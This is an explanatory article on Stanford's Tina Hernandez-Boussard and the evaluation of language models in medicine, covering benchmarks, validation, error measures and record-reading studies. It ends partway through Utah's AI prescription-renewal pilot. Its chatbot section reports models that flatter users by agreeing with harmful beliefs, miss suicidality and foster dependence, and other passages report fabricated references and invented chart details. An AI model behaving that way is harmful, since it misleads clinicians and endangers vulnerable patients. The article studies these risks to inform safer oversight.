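# Tina Hernandez-Boussard on evaluating large language models and generative AI in medicine

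## Who is Tina Hernandez-Boussard, and what does testing medical AI involve?

Tina Hernandez-Boussard is a professor of medicine at Stanford University and, since 2022, associate dean of research at its medical school. Her field is biomedical informatics, the study of how to store, analyse and use medical data. Her data come largely from electronic health records, which combine coded fields (diagnoses, prescriptions, laboratory values) with clinicians' free-text notes. Since 2023 she has co-written studies that test large language models on such records. She has also co-written commentaries on how hospitals and regulators should oversee generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images instead of only a score or a label.

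According to Stanford University, her degrees include a master's in public health, in epidemiology, from Yale (1993), a doctorate in computational biology from Lyon (1999) and a master's in health services research from Stanford (2013). Much of her earlier work was on risk-prediction models, which use facts about a patient to estimate the probability of some event. In Stanford Medicine's *The Data Driver*, she describes looking for features that identify patients at high risk from opioids, such as a history of addiction, and features associated with depression after a cancer diagnosis, such as loneliness.

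A good prediction does not produce a benefit by itself, as one of her group's recent papers illustrates. Stanford Medicine's *Lab News* summarises a study, led by Sara Keller, of 20,556 cancer patients and a model that predicts which of them will need acute care. The study projected savings of about $31 million over six years, but this assumes that staff, once warned, would prevent 35% of the avoidable episodes.

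She came to language models through her work on clinical notes. In a project that the National Cancer Institute funded from 2015 to 2020, her team set out to measure the quality of prostate cancer care from health records. Most of the relevant facts did not appear reliably in coded fields, so the team planned to annotate the free text using specially built medical dictionaries. A language model can attempt the same job from a plain instruction.

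### What language models do in a clinic

Developers train a large language model (LLM), such as GPT-5, on large amounts of text so that it produces or classifies text. Given a passage, the model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment, adds one of them to the passage, and repeats the step with the longer passage. Depending on the instruction, the result may be a summary, a yes-or-no label or a reply to a question.

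LLMs have three broad clinical uses. The first is searching a patient's chart to answer a doctor's questions about the patient's history. Stanford's ChatEHR does this, and 33 clinicians at Stanford Hospital were trying it out in mid-2025 (Stanford Report, 2025). The second is drafting text for staff, such as visit notes and replies to patients' messages. The third is talking to patients directly. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026), an account of a Stanford-Harvard report on the field, describes chatbots that triage symptoms, answer questions about medication and coach people with chronic disease. A clinician can catch a mistake in a chart search or a draft before it reaches the patient, but a chatbot's mistake may reach the patient without anyone checking it first.

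The best-known mistake is the hallucination, a statement by a model that reads as fact but is false or unsupported by its source. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. One summary called a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, "severe" when it was "moderate". That difference can decide whether a surgeon replaces the valve, and the summary's wording gave no sign of the error. Most of the feedback was favourable. When the physicians found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Omissions may be harder to notice because they leave no false sentence to check.

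### Five kinds of evidence

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a tool that condenses a patient's notes into one page before a clinic visit. Five kinds of evidence could inform the decision, and each can show something the previous one cannot.

The vendor will probably start with an exam-style benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. The usual one is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing examination. A high score is evidence that the underlying model can retrieve and apply textbook medicine. It is poor evidence that the model can summarise, because in an exam question the relevant facts have already been picked out and the correct answer is among the options. The score may also be a misleading measure of reasoning. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote such questions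 so that the correct choice became "none of the other answers". The medical reasoning stayed the same, but accuracy fell in all the leading models, in some by more than a third.

Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. Leading models scored 84–90% on exam-style tests and 45–69% on tests that imitate clinical practice. Those ranges come from separate studies with different tasks and scoring rules, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much performance drops. The review also cites a closer comparison, limited to diagnosis, in which accuracy was 82% when the model received a written case and 62.7% when the facts emerged over several turns of dialogue.

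So the hospital tests the tool on real records. Clinicians take a sample of charts, run the software and compare each summary with the notes behind it. Say that 50 of the sampled patients have a penicillin allergy, and that the tool reports one for 45 patients, 40 of them correctly. Its sensitivity (also called recall), the share of true cases that it finds, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its positive predictive value (or precision), the share of its positive findings that are correct, is 40/45, or 0.89. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, their harmonic mean:

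F1 = 2 × (0.80 × 0.89) / (0.80 + 0.89) ≈ 0.84

F1 is a convenient single figure, but it ignores how harmful each error is, and a missed allergy may be far more dangerous than a false one. A 2025 Viewpoint by Ben Van Calster and colleagues, which Stanford University lists among Hernandez-Boussard's publications, warns about this problem. It assessed 32 performance measures for models that estimate probabilities, and F1 was the only one to fail both of its tests. The first test was whether correct probabilities give the best expected score. The second was whether the measure either keeps to statistical performance or properly weighs the consequences of errors.

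Testing a model on real patient records reveals faults that an exam cannot. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarise 100 emergency visits and compared the results with the doctors' original notes. The models could write accurate summaries, but they also invented some details and left out relevant ones. The potential for harm from any single error was low on average, which is somewhat reassuring, but a rare summary can still mislead a doctor.

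A model that performs well in one hospital may not perform well in another. External validation means testing a model on data from an institution that played no part in building it, and it is rare for summarising tools. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of these tools, cites a review of 30 such studies, of which two included external validation and one analysed risks to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, so a hospital can infer almost nothing about its own charts from a rate reported elsewhere.

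Hernandez-Boussard worked on this problem before most of her work on LLMs. She is the last author of *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (de Hond, Shah and colleagues, 2023), a commentary that criticizes journals and regulators for asking developers to show "generalizability" without specifying what an algorithm should generalize to. It starts with internal validation, in which developers test an algorithm on unseen data from the same population. In cross-validation, they split the data into five or ten parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out and repeat until they have tested on every part. In bootstrapping, they draw 500 to 2,000 random samples with replacement, train on each and test on the original data. Either method corrects the over-optimism of judging a model on its own training data. De Hond and colleagues call internal validation "necessary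 but not sufficient" for safe use in the clinic.

Beyond it they distinguish three types of external validity, and they stretch the word "external" to take in later patients at the original hospital. For the summary tool the types would work out roughly as follows:

- Temporal: does it still perform on next year's notes at the same hospital, after staff have changed their templates? Clinicians and managers there need to know.
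- Geographical: does it perform at a hospital across the country, with different habits of writing? The new site needs this evidence, and so may manufacturers, insurers and governing bodies. If performance varies a great deal from place to place, the remedy may be to update the algorithm locally instead of looking for one version that fits everywhere.
- Domain: does a tool built for adult medicine work in paediatrics, or one built for hospital wards in a nursing home? A failure here may mean that the underlying relationships differ and that each setting needs its own algorithm.

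The paper does not call for all three types of validation every time. A model for deciding on prostate biopsies has no use outside its domain, so domain validation would be wasted effort. The paper asks developers to name the period, population and setting the algorithm is intended for, justify their choice of validation on that basis, and include a disclaimer about what they did not test.

The commentary covers predictive algorithms, and its scheme fits LLMs imperfectly. Internal validation requires knowing what data a model was developed on, but a hospital that licenses a general-purpose model seldom knows this and cannot say with confidence which notes resemble the training text. Predictions can also be checked against later outcomes, while a summary has no single correct version to check against, since two good summaries of the same chart may have hardly a sentence in common. The advice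 to match the test to the intended use still applies, and it probably matters more for a product that vendors sell for dozens of tasks.

None of this shows whether patients do better. To find out, the hospital needs a trial that randomly assigns some clinics or visits to use the summaries and others to carry on as before, then compares missed diagnoses, medication errors, admissions or deaths. Such a trial measures effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool in ordinary care improves patients' outcomes, rather than whether its output is accurate. An accurate tool can fail to improve outcomes because doctors ignore it or trust it too much. Handler reports studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even though they could have detected the error, and made worse decisions than they would have made without AI.

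Post-deployment monitoring, the last of the five, means repeatedly checking a tool's performance and effects once it is in use. It can reveal problems that a fixed-length trial will miss, such as a decline in performance after a software update. Our imagined hospital might put a button under each summary so that doctors can report errors. It should not rely on these reports alone, because a lack of reports could mean that the tool is reliable or just that doctors are busy. In *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, Griot and colleagues found that clinicians sent less feedback on a hospital's LLM assistant in routine use than during the pilot, and concluded that automated checks must supplement voluntary reports. Hernandez-Boussard's later proposals, including a four-phase framework, concern how a hospital should organise these stages.

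### The gap in the published evidence

Most published research is at the bottom of this scale. The standard reference is a 2025 systematic review in *JAMA* by Suhana Bedi and colleagues, in which Hernandez-Boussard was not involved. The reviewers classified 519 studies of LLMs in health care, published between January 2022 and February 2024, by the data used, the task tested and the quality measured. Only 5% used data from real patient care. Tests of medical knowledge, such as exam questions, made up 44.5%, while one study covered billing codes and four covered writing clinical notes. About 95% measured accuracy, about 16% measured fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2% measured whether a model's confidence matched its correctness.

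Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) report larger numbers in a newer review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*. They used LLMs to help sift the literature up to September 2025 and found 4,609 studies, of which 1,048 (23%) used real patient data. The difference between the two reviews' percentages is not good evidence of a trend, because the reviews used different methods and counted different things. The trial count is less open to doubt, with 19 of the 4,609 studies being prospective randomised trials with real patient data. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30.

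MedHELM is an ambitious attempt to give researchers a better test than exam questions. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) began with a list of what health workers do. After 29 clinicians from 14 specialties had reviewed a draft, the list had 121 tasks in five categories and 22 subcategories. The team then matched the list with 37 benchmarks. Thirteen of these were new, and 12 of the new ones came from health records. The team keeps 14 datasets private, partly to protect patients and partly so that developers cannot train on the answers.

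Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* gives a sample question. The model receives a note on a 70-year-old man and must calculate his HAS-BLED score, a tally of risk factors for serious bleeding. He gets one point each for his age, uncontrolled blood pressure, unstable clotting results and a past major bleed, and none for alcohol, liver disease or aspirin-type drugs. GPT-4o correctly answered 4, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 3.

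For free-text tasks no such key exists, so three LLMs act as a jury and grade each answer for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Nine models took the full set. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini came out on top, each winning 66% of head-to-head comparisons, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 63% at a cost 15% below DeepSeek R1's. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by category:

| Category | Benchmarks | Range across the nine models |
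|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

Bedi, Cui and colleagues suggest that free-text tasks suit the models, and that administrative work may involve data absent from their training. The scoring may also explain some of the difference. The jury graded most of the benchmarks in the top two rows, and it was generous, with average clarity scores above 4.7 out of 5. Every administrative benchmark used exact matching or F1, which give no credit for nearly correct answers.

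It remains unclear how far the jury can be trusted. The team compared its grades with those of clinicians on 56 answers from two benchmarks. Agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.43 among the clinicians themselves. But BERTScore, a simpler automatic measure of similarity in meaning, reached 0.44, and the jury's lead over it is small for a sample of this size. Coverage is also limited in places, since 15 of the 22 subcategories rely on a single benchmark. The team did not systematically test whether models signal uncertainty when they should.

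MedHELM makes a strong case against choosing a medical model from a general ranking. Gemini 2.0 Flash stood at the 86th percentile on general leaderboards but at the 44th on medical tasks. MedHELM moves much of the testing from exam questions to real records, but it leaves two of the five kinds of evidence, the trial and the monitoring, to whoever installs the software. Its rankings also go out of date quickly. The paper went online on 20 January 2026, and by 5 February the project's public leaderboard had GPT-5 in first place, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). GPT-5 was not among the nine models in the paper.

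## How well do language models handle medical text when her teams test them?

Four of the LLM studies that Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote tested models on a narrower job than the 121 tasks in MedHELM. The model reads a clinical note and reports whether it records a particular fact, such as the patient having diarrhoea or falling after an operation. Researchers need such facts for thousands of patients at a time, and it is slow for people to read every note. To test a model, the teams compared its labels for a sample of notes with labels made by people.

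### Moving to a second hospital

LLMs did best in a study that tested them on notes from a second hospital. In *Large language models outperform traditional natural language processing methods*, Patel, Davis and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with older language software on clinic notes about inflammatory bowel disease. Each program had to decide whether a note recorded abdominal pain, diarrhoea or blood in the stool. The older software combined expert-written rules, including synonyms for each symptom, with statistical models trained on labelled notes. The team developed both approaches at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), then ran them on 250 notes from Stanford.

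On 50 held-back UCSF notes, the older software was right 92% of the time for pain, 82% for diarrhoea and 80% for blood. GPT-4 was right 96%, 88% and 90% of the time. Its leads were between two and five notes, and none was statistically significant. At Stanford, the older software's accuracy fell to 61–62%, while GPT-4's stayed above 90%.

The 61% figure overstates how well the older software performed. About 70% of the Stanford notes recorded no abdominal pain, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored higher on that symptom, and the same was true for blood in the stool. The older software found only 28% of the notes with abdominal pain, while GPT-4 found 88%.

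Longer notes at Stanford probably widened the gap. At UCSF the team trimmed notes, where possible, to the section on the patient's recent history. At Stanford the team gave the programs whole notes, because it wanted a harder test that needed no local preparation. The older software was trained on trimmed notes, so its sharp decline at Stanford reflects longer texts as well as a new hospital, and a programmer could perhaps have fixed the problem with length. But GPT-4 handled both changes at once. Its prompts took three months to develop, while the older software took nearly two years to build and test. Google's PaLM-2 was about as accurate as GPT-4 at Stanford using the same prompts.

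When GPT-4 made mistakes on pain and bleeding, it tended to record mild, improving or infrequent symptoms as absent. For example, it classed blood in the stools three times a week as no bleeding. A drug study that relied on these labels might therefore overstate how many patients had recovered. Both LLMs also made arithmetic errors when a doctor gave separate stool counts for morning and evening, and they struggled with contradictions left by copying old text into new notes. Patel and colleagues found no significant differences by gender, race, age or diagnosis, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to test fairness properly.

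### One hundred falls

When a patient falls after surgery but has no specific injury, the fall may never get a diagnosis code. In *Improving postsurgical fall detection for older Americans using LLM-driven analysis*, Pillai, Blumke and colleagues (2024) used three small open models, Mixtral-8×7B, Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B, to look for such falls in the notes of patients aged 50 or over.

A keyword filter searched 8.4 million Stanford notes and kept 321,685 with a possible mention of a fall. The models then read only the sentences around each mention. For the test, two health professionals labelled 600 notes, of which 260 recorded a new fall. The team tried each model with instructions alone ("zero-shot") and with three labelled examples added ("few-shot").

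The team preferred Mixtral without examples, which had a sensitivity of 0.67 and a positive predictive value of 0.81. Take 100 notes that each record a real fall:

- Falls found: 0.67 × 100 = 67
- Falls missed: 100 − 67 = 33
- Notes flagged in total: 67 / 0.81 ≈ 83
- False alarms: 83 − 67 = 16

F1 follows from these counts. Writing sensitivity and positive predictive value as fractions of them and simplifying the harmonic mean gives

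F1 = (2 × found) / (2 × found + missed + false alarms) = 134 / (134 + 33 + 16) ≈ 0.73

The same arithmetic for every combination at Stanford gives a surprising ranking:

| Model and prompt | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, with examples | 93 | 7 | 38 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA3-8B, with examples | 90 | 10 | 35 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B, no examples | 87 | 13 | 36 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA3-8B, no examples | 70 | 30 | 20 | 0.74 |
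| Mixtral-8×7B, no examples | 67 | 33 | 16 | 0.73 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, with examples | 56 | 44 | 5 | 0.70 |

Pillai and colleagues chose Mixtral, which ranks fifth of six on F1, because they cared more about avoiding false alarms than about finding every fall. Whether that was sensible depends on the use. Gemma with examples finds 26 more falls than Mixtral but raises about 22 more false alarms, so Mixtral is the better choice only if a false alarm does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as a detected fall does good. That could be true in research on who falls and why, where false cases can distort the results. It seems unlikely for a nurse checking flagged charts, who can dismiss a false alarm in a minute.

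When given no examples, all three models wrongly flagged the same 20 notes for falls, and 17 of those notes described a fall in the patient's past. All three also counted it as a fall when a patient ate some quiche and "fell full after 5 bites".

A fall may appear in several notes, so the 33 missed notes may represent fewer than 33 missed patients. But the keyword filter also missed falls, which the figure of 0.67 largely leaves out. Of 2,345 patients with a diagnosis code for a fall, 23% had no note that passed the filter, in some cases because nobody had written the fall down.

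The team also didn't compare the LLMs with rules alone on the same labelled notes, so the study doesn't establish that hospitals need an LLM for this job. Pillai and colleagues cite an earlier set of keyword rules that reached a sensitivity of 0.96 and a positive predictive value of 0.92 at a single site. The comparison is loose because those rules were tested on different notes, and Patel's results are a reason to expect such rules to do worse at other sites.

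The second test was at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US health system for former military personnel. Mixtral without examples reached a sensitivity of 0.94 and a positive predictive value of 0.93 there, far above its Stanford results. The model alone does not explain the improvement. The published figures imply that Mixtral correctly left about 88% of the no-fall notes unflagged at Stanford and about 89% at the VHA, so it was about equally good at avoiding false alarms at both sites.

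The model's positive predictive value was higher on the VHA notes than on Stanford's, partly because it found more of the falls and partly because 60% of the VHA notes recorded a fall, compared with 43% at Stanford. If the VHA notes had recorded falls at Stanford's rate, the value there would have been about 0.87.

The VHA falls were probably easier to recognise as well. VHA hospitals file official fall reports, and the team drew many of its 200 test notes from the hours after a report or the month before one. The human annotators also agreed with each other more often on the VHA notes, with an agreement score of 0.95 compared with 0.84 at Stanford.

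Adding examples to the prompt helped two of the three models at Stanford but hurt performance at the VHA. Gemma's positive predictive value at the VHA dropped from 0.94 to 0.62, barely better than flagging every note. Pillai and colleagues suggest that three examples could not represent the many note styles in a national system.

### Does the case against F1 apply here?

In their Viewpoint on performance measures, Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues reject F1 for models that estimate probabilities. Its preprint, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), uses the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a woman with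 cancer.

Among 894 women, the model caught 414 of 434 cancers and raised 164 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.82. Its probabilities were too low on average, and when the team corrected them, they became more accurate but F1 got worse. Higher probabilities push more women over the threshold, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. F1 gives false alarms and missed cancers equal weight.

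Van Calster and colleagues recommend net benefit instead, which subtracts false alarms from true cases after weighting them by their relative harm. With a 10% threshold, each false alarm counts for one ninth of a detected cancer:

Net benefit = 414/894 − (164/894 × 1/9) ≈ 0.44

The comparison of Mixtral and Gemma above used the same logic.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the record-reading studies. A model that answers only "fall" or "no fall" gives no probability, so the test of whether correct probabilities earn the best score cannot be applied. Van Calster and colleagues also make no claims about tasks such as finding lesions, where nobody can say exactly what counts as a true negative.

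The complaint about harm does apply here. The falls study has a well-defined set of negatives, the 340 notes without a new fall, and F1 ignores the ones the model gets right. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. Mixtral's F1 is 0.73 for spotting falls, but the same answers give about 0.83 for spotting notes without one. Pillai and colleagues avoid much of the problem by reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value separately, as do Patel and colleagues, so readers can weigh the errors themselves.

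The criticism matters more for *Understanding Reasons for Oral Anticoagulation Nonprescription in Atrial Fibrillation* (Somani, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses F1 as its main measure. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can lead to clots and strokes. Anticoagulants lower the risk, but 7,712 of the 35,737 patients in the study had no active prescription for one. Three annotators labelled the reasons for nonprescription in 910 notes from 771 patients. The team then compared GPT-4 with ClinicalBERT, an older kind of model that sorts text into categories, which they trained for the task.

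GPT-4 scored a macro-F1 of 0.79 and ClinicalBERT 0.69. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each reason, so a rare reason counts as much as a common one. A model could score 0.79 by being fairly good on every reason, or by being excellent on some and poor on others. The score also doesn't show whether a model mostly misses reasons or mostly reports ones that aren't there.

The team had GPT-4 read the notes of the other 90% of patients, and it found a documented reason in 61.1% of notes. The most common reasons were use of an antiplatelet drug instead (23.3%), therapeutic inertia (failure to start treatment that the patient should have, 21.0%), and a low burden of atrial fibrillation (17.1%). Any bias in the model's labels would also bias these percentages. The study is good evidence that all three reasons are common, but the gap between the first two is too small to rank them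 with confidence.

### Which notes, and which models

Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice that a test set should contain at least 100 to 200 cases in its smaller category. The advice concerns prediction models, but it is a reasonable standard here. The Stanford falls sample meets it, with 260 notes in its smaller category. The VHA sample had only 80, and the bowel-disease test had about 76 notes with abdominal pain at Stanford and 14 at UCSF.

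The published confidence intervals understate the uncertainty that comes from small samples. Patel and colleagues report GPT-4's sensitivity for pain at Stanford as 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.92. That width matches a calculation on all 250 notes, but sensitivity depends only on the 76 or so that recorded pain. Using only those notes gives an interval of roughly 0.81 to 0.95. GPT-4's lead over the older software is still clear with the wider interval, but a difference between two good LLMs might not be.

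The choice of notes matters most in the work on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). An earlier study, *Measuring quality-of-care in treatment of young children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* (Pillai, Posada and colleagues, 2024), used language models to measure whether paediatricians followed treatment guidelines for children aged four to six. Hernandez-Boussard and the Stanford paediatrician Yair Bannett were among its co-authors. *AI may help researchers with medical chart review, Stanford Medicine study finds* (Digitale, 2024) describes a separate Stanford project that trained an LLM on 501 notes to check whether children on new ADHD drugs had received the right follow-up.

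In 2026, Bannett and colleagues compared three models on ADHD care and rated their explanations as well as their accuracy. Their test sample included every case on which the models disagreed. This used annotators' time efficiently, because at least one model must be wrong when they disagree, but it also made the sample harder than ordinary notes.

Suppose three models agree on 900 of 1,000 notes, and annotators label all 100 disagreements plus 100 of the other notes. If one model gets 60% of the disagreements right and 96% of the rest, its accuracy is 78% on the labeled sample but about 92% on all 1,000 notes. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each group by its true size. Mistakes shared by all the models are a harder problem, because they occur in notes on which the models agree, and few of those are labeled. The 20 notes that every model got wrong in the falls study are examples.

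Rating a model's explanations can catch a correct label that rests on a bad reason. It can also make a wrong label easy to spot, as when Gemma explained that the patient "fell after eating 5 bites of quiche". But the explanation comes from the same model as the label, and a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that the label is right.

The bowel-disease, anticoagulant and falls studies all used models from 2023 and early 2024, which are several generations old. *Beyond GPT-4*, a 2026 commentary on clinical guidelines, argues that limits found in GPT-4-era models may not apply to newer ones. Current models would probably make fewer errors in arithmetic and about foods such as quiche, but they could not recover a fall that the keyword filter had already removed.

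### Is GPT-5 "fragile"?

In October 2025 Handler, Sharma and Hernandez-Boussard published a commentary in *Nature Medicine* titled "The fragile intelligence of GPT-5 in medicine". A model can have a high average score and still be fragile if it answers a question correctly but fails on a slightly altered version.

Other researchers have tested for this directly. In *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI*, Gu, Topol and colleagues (2025) stress-tested six leading models on six widely used medical benchmarks. According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning (2025), small changes caused large swings in the results, and models often gave the right answer even after the researchers had removed key information, such as the medical image. A model that can answer a question about a scan without seeing it is probably exploiting patterns in how people write exam questions. Gemma failed in a similar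 way on real notes at the VHA, where its performance collapsed after the team added three examples to its prompt.

Average performance has since risen a great deal. In *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner*, Florea, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 beat GPT-4o by more than 25 percentage points on MedXpertQA, a benchmark of difficult medical questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* covers a *Nature Medicine* study that compared general models with two products built for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, against 89.6% and 88.4% for the specialist tools. On realistic health conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, while the specialist tools scored just over 60%. The conversation results are more informative, because some public exam questions may have been in the newer models'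 training data.

The gains are uneven. Arya Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on successive stages of a clinical case (HealthDay, 2026). The models named the final diagnosis with high accuracy but were worse at differential diagnosis, the listing of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* adds that this weakness appears when information is scarce, as it usually is when a patient first arrives.

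Studies of GPT-5 in single specialties also had mixed results. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, GPT-5 scored 92.8% on a training exam and rarely hallucinated in treatment plans for 60 realistic cases. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, it matched or beat senior orthopaedic trainees on their exam but fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, even for some answers that were correct and well reasoned. These findings are compatible because drafting a treatment plan and citing the literature are different tasks.

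These findings support a limited version of the charge. GPT-5's competence varies sharply with the task and with how much information it receives, and a high exam score does not show where it will fail. The findings are weaker evidence of fragility in the strict sense, because average scores can rise whether or not models are fragile. Settling that question would require testing newer models on altered questions like those of Gu and colleagues. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the studies of it published in 2026 provide little evidence about the models released since.

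## What worries her about AI that treats patients directly?

GPT-5's uneven performance matters most when a patient uses it alone. In 2026 Hernandez-Boussard co-wrote a paper on mental-health chatbots and two commentaries on a Utah program in which an AI renews prescriptions. An earlier study from her group measured bias in models that classify what people write about their mental health.

### Chatbots for mental health

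Lee, Handler, Mungle and Hernandez-Boussard published the chatbot paper in the journal of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA). They reviewed clinical, regulatory and behavioural-health literature, including reports of harm. AMIA's *Building Safer Artificial Intelligence Mental Health Chatbots* (2026), an outline of the paper for a webinar, lists the main dangers. A chatbot may fail to recognise that a user is suicidal, or may reinforce a harmful belief by agreeing with the user (sycophancy). Its answers may be biased or hallucinated, and vulnerable people may come to depend on it emotionally.

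Sycophancy and dependency are hard to detect with the kinds of tests described so far because both can build up over many messages. A tester who grades one reply at a time might pass a chatbot that gradually strengthens a delusion.

Regulation also has gaps. Companies can avoid the rules for medical devices by marketing a chatbot as a "wellness" tool, and most of the rules are older than the technology. Lee and colleagues want regulators to treat behavioural health as a high-risk field and require companies to meet standards of evidence before they deploy chatbots at scale.

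They propose a three-stage framework centred on transparency, standardised evaluation and continuous oversight, with responsibility shared among developers, regulators, clinicians, researchers and professional societies. For a chatbot that coaches anxious students, transparency could mean that the developer discloses which model it uses and what happens when a student mentions suicide. Standardised evaluation could mean that researchers test every competing product on the same simulated crises. Oversight could mean that clinicians report harms to a regulator and the developer repeats the tests after each update. Sharing this work is harder than in a hospital because no institution checks the app for the student who downloads it.

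The framework is a proposal drawn from the literature, according to the abstract on Stanford University's list of her publications. The team did not test whether applying it to a chatbot reduced harm to users. Nobody can tell from a collection of reported harms how common they are, because the number of conversations that went well is unknown.

Other researchers have since built a tool that could be used in the evaluation stage. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulate users with particular psychiatric vulnerabilities and aims in the conversation. They look for what they call "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", which a test of single replies would probably miss. Testing with simulated users puts nobody at risk and allows a fair comparison between products, but it cannot show whether real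 users get better.

### Does a label change the answer?

Hernandez-Boussard's group has measured bias more directly than any other danger on the list. She is the last author of *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which compared ten LLMs with four older text classifiers. The models had to detect depression, stress, suicide risk and similar problems in eight datasets. Six came from Reddit, one from text-message-like posts, and one from emails from cancer patients at Stanford.

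Most of the texts did not identify the writer's background, so the team made 60 versions of each, adding labels for gender, race, religion, nationality, sexuality, age or a combination, such as "Black female youth". Because the rest of the text stayed the same, any systematic difference between versions must come from the label.

The team measured fairness with equalised odds, which compares two rates across groups: sensitivity and the share of non-cases that a model wrongly flags. A score of zero means that both rates are the same for every group. Averaging the published results over the eight datasets gives the following, for models that received no worked examples in the prompt:

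| Model | Average F1 (%) | Average fairness gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MentalRoBERTa (older classifier) | 70.1 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4 | 66.2 | 23.9 |
| Llama2-13B | 55.1 | 26.8 |
| Llama2-7B | 53.2 | 26.0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 47.0 | 35.9 |

MentalRoBERTa scores better on average on both measures, but it had an advantage because its developers trained it on social media posts about mental health. On the emails from cancer patients, the only dataset from health records, it was slightly more accurate than GPT-4 (94.3% versus 91.9%) but much less fair, with a gap of 28.0% versus 10.1%. A hospital choosing between them for patients' messages should give the email result more weight than the averages.

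Wang and colleagues report that larger LLMs tend to be less biased. The smallest models did badly, which supports this claim. But the larger of the two Llama2 models was marginally less fair than the smaller one, and comparing models from the same family is a better test of the effect of size.

All the models did poorly at sorting Reddit users into five categories of suicide risk. GPT-4 with worked examples had the best F1, 37.2%. Gemma-7B had the smallest fairness gap on this task, 16.5%, but its F1 was only 26.1%. A model that is equally wrong about every group can have a small fairness gap, so a fairness score means little without an accuracy score.

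The team also tried to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. They tested four approaches:

- telling the model to ignore demographic information
- asking it how its answer would change if the writer were, for example, female instead of male
- having it answer from the point of view of someone in a particular group
- asking it to check its previous answer for bias and correct it

Wang and colleagues report that such prompts reduced bias with little loss of accuracy. This is encouraging, but the bias came from a line the researchers had inserted, which a model can quite easily ignore when told to. In real messages, a writer's background may show in dialect, names or the events described, which are much harder to ignore.

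The team also concluded that giving models three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning improved both accuracy and fairness. For GPT-4, the published figures support only the accuracy claim. Its F1 rose on all eight datasets, but its average fairness gap fell only from 23.9% to 23.6%, and the gap widened on four of the datasets. For the other three models, the average gap shrank by less than one percentage point.

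The study shows that a few words about who is writing can change a model's judgement of the same text, which is a good reason to include such variations in any standard test of chatbots. But the study tested classification rather than conversation, and its models date from 2024 or earlier, so it doesn't show how biased a current chatbot is.

### What Utah lets Doctronic's AI do

In a regulatory sandbox, a government suspends some rules so that a company can try a product under agreed conditions. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024. In January 2026 the state announced a 12-month agreement with the startup Doctronic (Deseret News, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against the company if it follows a contract on safety and privacy, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*.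 The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression.

A patient who needs a renewal talks with the AI, which verifies the medication, checks for allergies and drug interactions, and asks about new side effects and whether the treatment is still working. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported a $4 fee, with a free video visit for patients whose requests the AI does not approve.

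Review by doctors loosens in three phases, which the state described in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026):

1. A doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Doctors review only a random sample.

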